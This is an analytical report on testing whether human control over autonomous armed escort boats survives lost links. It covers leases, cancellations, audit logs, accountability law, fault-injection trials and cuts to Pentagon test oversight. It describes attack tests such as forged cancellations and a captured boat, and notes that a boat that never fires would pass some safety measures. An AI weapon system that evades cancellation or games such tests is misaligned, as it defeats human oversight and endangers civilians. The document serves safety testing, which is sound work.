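People miss many changes when they have to find them unaided. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, report that people watching a simulated airspace missed up to 48 per cent of significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. They missed 30 per cent even while watching continuously, so the interruption explains only part of the problem. St. John and Smallman recommend that the computer keep a list of changes that users can sort by importance.

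But an extra display can make matters worse. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, tested 62 students in a simulation of a frigate's air defence. One group had no extra display, another had a timeline of approaching aircraft, and a third had a table of changes. The researchers blanked the screen for 24 seconds and asked questions about the mission.

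| Display | Average time to first action after the interruption |
|---|---|
| No extra display | 2.1 seconds |
| Timeline | 3.0 seconds |
| Table of changes | 2.6 seconds |

The students' eye movements and decisions took up to a minute to recover fully from the interruption, even when their first action was quick. Students with an extra display spent only about 4 to 7 per cent of their time looking at it after the interruption, yet they neglected the edge of the radar screen. Those with the timeline also defended the ship less well than those with no extra display.

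The results conflict partly because the tasks differed. The students in the air-defence simulation had to classify aircraft and fire missiles while they caught up, whereas the aircraft supervisors mainly had to revise plans. For the convoy, the safest reading is that a summary should replace work rather than add another panel to watch. It should start with uses of force, missing boats and craft that threaten the merchant ships, and show where each one is now.

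One officer is unlikely to be enough for twelve boats. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people who had to intervene on simulated ships. They did worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds to intervene rather than 60, and without decision support.

*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* suggests running a copy of a ship's AI in the control centre during short breaks in the link, so that operators can follow what the ship is probably doing. After 40 minutes the copy would be unreliable, because it would lack too much of what the boats had detected. It could still be useful at minute 50, because any difference between its prediction and the boats' actual positions would show the officer where to look first.

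These experiments did not measure how far people defer to a machine's account of what they missed, but research on automation in general gives reason for concern. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people sometimes followed a computer's wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The convoy's officers have less to check the boats' account against, because the boats' own logs are almost the only evidence. When an officer reviews an engagement, the display should therefore play the camera recording and prompt for a judgement before showing the boat's label. This takes time, so it suits reviews of past attacks better than decisions about a craft closing on a ship.

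Waiting until somebody has checked the whole area is dangerous if an officer needs a minute to regain a clear picture and an attack leaves 63 seconds to respond. The commander can instead restore authority in stages, so that the boats in each sector may defend crewed ships as soon as an officer has confirmed that sector.

### Bringing the boats back

The boats also have to rejoin the convoy safely, which is difficult if one cannot determine its position. Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, using ten simulated drones over a grid of 25 zones. The swarm patrolled the central zone, and no drone was allowed to leave the grid. In two of the other zones, a drone could drift out without detecting it.

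The lost drone keeps a list of every zone it might be in. Before each move, its software checks that the move would be safe from every zone on the list. For example, if the drone may be in either of two zones on the northern edge, the software blocks any move north. The software updates the list after each move and whenever the drone detects a border, until the drone reaches the central zone.

Burns and colleagues tried four starting lists. The software found a safe way back for three of them, and the trips took between 16 and 263 seconds. Starting from the same corner zone, a drone took 38 seconds when its list had two zones and 66 seconds when the list had four. The remaining list had the five zones along the northern edge. No move was safe from all five, so the drone stayed where it was. A convoy boat with no safe move should also stop, and ask for help once it has a link.

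A drone that gets back waits for the swarm to pass and then joins it, because it might keep missing the others if it resumed its old route immediately. The convoy's boats should likewise wait in an agreed lane until the ship gives them a sector. Burns and colleagues allowed for only one lost drone at a time and left calculating safe routes on a real drone's hardware to future work, so the method is not yet ready for two groups returning at once.

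An operator may need to steer a boat by hand during its return, and handing control back to the software carries its own risk. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studied drones whose navigation software keeps a memory of recent events. A temporary human override could degrade that memory and increase the risk of collision afterwards. Resetting the memory did not consistently help, but software designed to account for the interruption did better. The convoy's operators should therefore watch a boat's steering for a while after handing back control, before the commander restores the boat's authority to use force.

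### Who answers for what the boats did

In 2019 the states negotiating in Geneva affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because states cannot transfer accountability to machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI. Officials must document every transfer of that accountability. For the convoy, the records should name both the person who set the lease and the person who commanded the escort.

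An inquiry has to establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data, so the log needs to record these details as well as the attack itself.

| Question for the inquiry | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the attack? | The signed order, its limits and expiry time, and who approved the lease |
| What had the boat received? | Its latest order number and version vector |
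| When did it fire? | Its clock time, and its neighbours' times for comparison |
| What did it detect? | Raw camera and radar recordings, and reports it used from other boats |
| Why did the software allow the attack? | The software version and the result of every check, including for attacks it blocked |
| What did people know? | What the officers' displays showed, and why the commander cancelled the authority |

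An inquiry needs the raw recordings, because a log containing only the label "attack craft" would repeat the mistake under investigation. State A may not want State B's boats to hold its recordings, but those boats can hold digital fingerprints of the recordings instead. Kuessner and colleagues use fingerprints that reveal nothing about the data but make later changes detectable, so an inquiry could check that State A had handed over the original recording. If the recording was lost when a boat sank, the fingerprint can't be used to recover it.

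Even with a complete log, there may be no one who deserves blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions, because the programmers may have warned of its limits, the commander could not predict them, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

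*Law at the Speed of AI* gives a partial answer from civil law. A person can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm without foreseeing exactly how it would happen, so an AI system's unpredictability is part of the risk its user accepts. Someone who arms a boat for 30 minutes without a link can foresee that it might attack after circumstances change.

The answer is weaker in criminal law, because war crimes generally require intent or a similarly guilty state of mind. A commander who took reasonable care may have committed no crime even if civilians died. The law on commanders' responsibility for their subordinates does not fit well either, because it depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, which a boat cannot do. But after minute 50 the commander has the boats' reports, and a commander who learns that a boat has fired on fishing vessels and rearms it without finding out why would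 be much harder to excuse.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty. Victims could then claim against the state, but this would not satisfy people who think that someone must be guilty of a wrongful killing. Under her proposal, if A1 sank a fishing boat at minute 28, State A would be liable even if an inquiry found that the commander, the testers and the officials who approved the lease had all acted reasonably.

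## Testing whether human control survives a lost link

Investigators of A1's attack would ask what the testers had established before the convoy sailed. The claim "The boats remain under human control" is too vague for any test to disprove, but testers can break it into five claims with numerical pass marks. The pass marks below are illustrative and assume a 30-minute lease.

| Claim | What testers measure | Pass mark for the convoy |
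|---|---|---|
| The boats stop in time | Longest time from the commander's cancellation until no boat is still making an attack it could break off | 30 minutes and 4 seconds |
| The boats stay within their authority | Engagements after the lease expires or outside the order's limits | None |
| The force stays within its allowance | Total engagements by all groups | Six at most |
| The log is complete | Share of events in the testers' own record that also appear in the merged log | Every use of force, and 99 per cent of other events |
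| People regain an accurate picture | Time from reconnection until an officer correctly answers questions about the boats | 45 seconds for one sector, five minutes for the whole area |

The four extra seconds allow for clock error. Testers should report the longest stopping time rather than the average, because an average of 12 minutes could include one boat that stayed armed for an hour. They also need their own record of events, such as film from cameras on the test range, because a log that omits an attack looks the same as one from a period when no attack happened.

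A boat that never fires would meet the first three pass marks. In the 2023 Department of Defense directive, the definition of minimising failures excludes "never engaging targets" as a way to reach the lowest possible risk. Testers should therefore also count how often the boats defended a merchant ship when the order allowed it.

### From a model to the sea

Model checking comes first because it can be done without boats. The designer writes the authority rules as a small program, and a checker tries every possible order of events to find any that break a rule. Suppose A1 passes its engagement right to A2 but subtracts it from its own records only after sending it. The checker would find that A1's computer can restart between the two steps, leaving both boats with the same right. Hundreds of sea trials could miss this fault because the restart has to happen within a fraction of a second.

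If each boat can be in eight states, three boats have 512 combinations and twelve have about 69 billion, so designers often check a few boats and argue that larger groups would behave the same way. The checker also tests only the designer's model of the rules, so it can miss mistakes in the software aboard the boats.

Simulation can find such mistakes because it runs the real software on a simulated sea. Testers can try all 2,047 ways of splitting twelve boats into two groups and choose when to cut each link. Random cuts are inefficient. If a fault appears only when the link fails in the one second between recording a right and firing, one random cut in an hour-long mission will hit that second about once in 3,600 runs. Testers should time cuts for moments like this and add random cuts to cover moments nobody thought of.

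Simulated jamming tends to cut off messages completely, but under real jamming a small boat's link may work for half a second at a time or in one direction only, because its antenna pitches with the waves. Hardware trials can begin on a bench, with cables between the radios and a device that weakens the signal. At sea, testers need a range where they may transmit noise, as the AUKUS partners did when they attacked robotic vehicles in South Australia. Testers can replace the weapon with a recorder on each boat's firing circuit.

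Testing the fifth claim requires exercises with commanders, who should not know when the link will fail. While the boats are cut off, the commander writes down what each group is probably doing, and the testers later compare this with what the boats did. After reconnection, the testers freeze the display at intervals and ask the officer where the boats are and which have fired. State B's officer has to take part, because the two states may understand the same caveat differently. In some exercises the link should work throughout, so that the testers can measure how much the officers contribute when nothing is wrong.

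### How Jepsen breaks databases

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to test whether a system's guarantees still hold. Jepsen, a project run by the engineer Kyle Kingsbury, does this to databases that keep copies of their data on several computers. In a typical test, several programs write unique values to the database and record which writes it confirms. Meanwhile, the test software cuts network connections, freezes or kills processes, and sometimes changes clocks. It then repairs everything, reads the data back, and checks whether any confirmed writes are missing.

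MariaDB Galera Cluster is one such database, and MariaDB promises "no lost transactions" in its documentation. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) ran it on three computers while killing processes and cutting the network. In one run, the database lost roughly 19 seconds of confirmed writes to four records, including all 25 entries in one of them. The fault appeared only once every few hours of testing, and Kingsbury considers it unlikely to affect ordinary users. MariaDB rates it critical and lists it as unresolved in its *Galera* bug entry.

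If the convoy's boats kept their engagement rights in a database with this fault, the missing seconds of data could include the record of an attack. The group would then treat a used right as available, and the force could exceed its limit of six.

In 2020 Jepsen tested a mechanism closer to the convoy's leases, the locks in etcd, a program that other systems use to coordinate servers. A lock is supposed to let only one process at a time change something, and in etcd it depends on a lease. With two-second leases and processes freezing every five seconds, the test lost about 18 per cent of confirmed updates. As etcd's developers explain, a process that freezes can lose its lock and then resume work alongside the new holder. The remedy is to number each lock and have the protected resource reject any request that carries an older number.

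A boat's planning software could likewise check its lease, freeze for a minute, and then try to fire after the lease had ended. The separate checking device at the firing circuit should block that shot. Testers can test this by freezing the planner after it checks the lease and before it fires.

Faults that are harmless on their own can also cause damage in combination. Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, tested a messaging system and saw no data loss from simple network cuts, pauses or crashes. But one simulated power failure combined with pauses left the computers holding different data, even after the network recovered and he restarted them all. This is a reason to cut the boats' power during a jamming trial. Kingsbury cautions that such tests can show that bugs exist but can't prove that there are none.

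### Six tests for the convoy

| Test | What the testers do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Clean split | Separate the boats into seven and five from minute 10 to minute 50, and send attackers towards both groups | A seventh engagement, an attack after the lease ends at minute 40, or a group that holds rights but lets a permitted target through |
| One-way link | Block only the orders, then only the reports | The ship's display shows the boats as disarmed after a cancellation they never received, or a boat stays armed because it cannot acknowledge a cancellation it did receive |
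| Flickering link | Restore the link for one second in every 15 | The boats spend most of the mission holding fire, or a repeated message gives two boats the same right |
| False cancellation | Send a forged cancellation, then replay an old genuine one after the commander has issued fresh authority | The boats disarm |
| Captured boat | Give a hostile team control of one boat and its valid key | Other boats fire at a track that only this boat reported, or accept an order that it signed |
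| Reconnection during an engagement | Deliver a genuine cancellation at each second of a one-minute attack | A boat continues when it could have broken off, or breaks off and leaves no trace of the attack in its log |

The flickering link tests the safeguard for reconnection. If the boats hold fire for ten seconds each time the link returns, and it returns every 15 seconds, they can't start an engagement for two-thirds of the time. The designer's limit on repeated holds should prevent this.

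Testers should mix genuine cancellations in with the false ones and count both kinds of error. A boat that obeys a false cancellation leaves a merchant ship less protected, but software that screens orders too strictly may reject the commander's real order to stop, which is usually worse.

A captured boat may keep firing until its ammunition runs out, so the force passes that test if the other boats stay within their limits. The six tests can be combined into 15 pairs, and the NATS result suggests running those too. For example, the hostile team could use its captured boat while the link cuts in and out.

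### How many trials are enough

Boats with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would complete 300 independent trials without a failure about 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99^300). If the boats complete all 300 without a failure, testers can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. They cannot claim a much lower rate with the same confidence, because boats with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent would pass the same test 22 per cent of the time.

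In general, showing that the rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time needed at two trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. Few programmes could run that many full missions at sea, and exercises with commanders will probably stay in the top row. Parts of the system are easier to test. Testers can run 3,000 half-hour leases in about 125 hours by using twelve lease timers at once on a bench.

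The trials must also be independent. Suppose the testers run 30 trials a day for ten days, and whether the boats fail depends entirely on that day's weather. The testers then have ten independent trials rather than 300, and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

The calculation is even less reliable against an adversary, because it assumes that wartime conditions will resemble a random draw from the test conditions. Suppose the boats always fail under one particular pattern of jamming, which comes up in one trial in 2,000. They would probably pass 300 trials, but an enemy who discovered the pattern could use it every time. Having a team play the enemy and search for such patterns gives better evidence than running more random trials, although the team could still miss one.

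Software updates cause another problem because, strictly, 3,000 clean trials of version 7 are evidence only about version 7. If the developers release a new version every month, repeating the whole series would take 100 trials a day. They can rerun the model checking and simulations automatically, but they can't run sea trials that fast. This is another reason to keep the lease timer and firing check on a separate device. If that device's software doesn't change, much of the evidence about it still applies after an update to the planner.

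### The rules in the directive and the 2026 memorandum

The directive requires hardware and software checks, tests by developers and realistic operational tests. The tests must account for adversaries who adapt and include repeated attempts to attack the system's software. These rules cover every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it and whether or not the central test office oversees it.

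Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when parts interact. In the July 2026 swarm study, for example, four machines' permitted actions added up to a forbidden one. Testers therefore need to test the convoy's boats together in groups.

After the initial operational tests, testers must check that any change to the system leaves critical safety features working, using automated tools wherever feasible. They must also identify any new "operating states". A boat's states might include linked, cut off and holding fire after reconnection. Each new or revised state gets further tests as the Pentagon's test director requires, and a change in how the system moves between states may mean repeating the operational test of the whole system. Adding the ten-second hold would create a new state and new ways of entering and leaving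 the others.

The directive does not specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. It also requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That is sensible, but every correction makes some earlier test evidence out of date.

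The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also ordered a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", so the methods could reasonably include tests of lost links. But the memorandum allows methods to be classified. If they are, State B's reviewers might never see the standard that State A's boats had passed.

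### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to provide an independent check on weapons. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said the cuts would remove redundant work that the law did not require, speed up fielding and save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

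The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The audit also lists posts by area, though its figures for before the cuts add up to only 89. Naval warfare, the area most likely to cover armed boats, went from 15 posts to six and then back up to eight. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of that fall came from cancelled and merged programmes, so it overstates the loss of scrutiny.

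Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which is especially harmful to testing weapons under jamming. The order also ended contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the office's test data. The CBS News article *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* describes the notice that stopped all of the institute's work for DOT&E. For about two months, staff had trouble accessing test data.

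Much of this evidence comes from employees who may want a larger office, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to ensure adequate testing. But nobody disputes that the number of posts fell. This also matters for the directive, because the extra tests for new operating states depend on DOT&E's direction, and an understaffed office may not notice that a boat has acquired a new state.

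In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid testing. The directive would still require tests of a boat bought this way, but the service that wanted the boat might be the only judge of the results.

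The policies also need updating. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, such as involving testers earlier and using digital copies of weapons for repeated tests. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote in an August letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had addressed none of the recommendations. The letter came from critics of the cuts, but it cites GAO's findings page by page.

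The public can now see less of the results. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that DOT&E had pulled all its public reports from its website. According to the watchdog group POGO, the Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still online on August 17, but without links to them. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a report on which jamming pattern disarms a boat would help an enemy. But the law already lets DOT&E classify such details, as long as it also gives Congress an unclassified version.

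The Pentagon is speeding up its use of uncrewed systems. Its new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A test programme that started in early December 2026 and ran two trials a day could complete about 600 by then. If none failed and the software never changed, those trials would support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. State B should therefore ask for State A's test records, including the failures and the software versions, before it agrees to sail.
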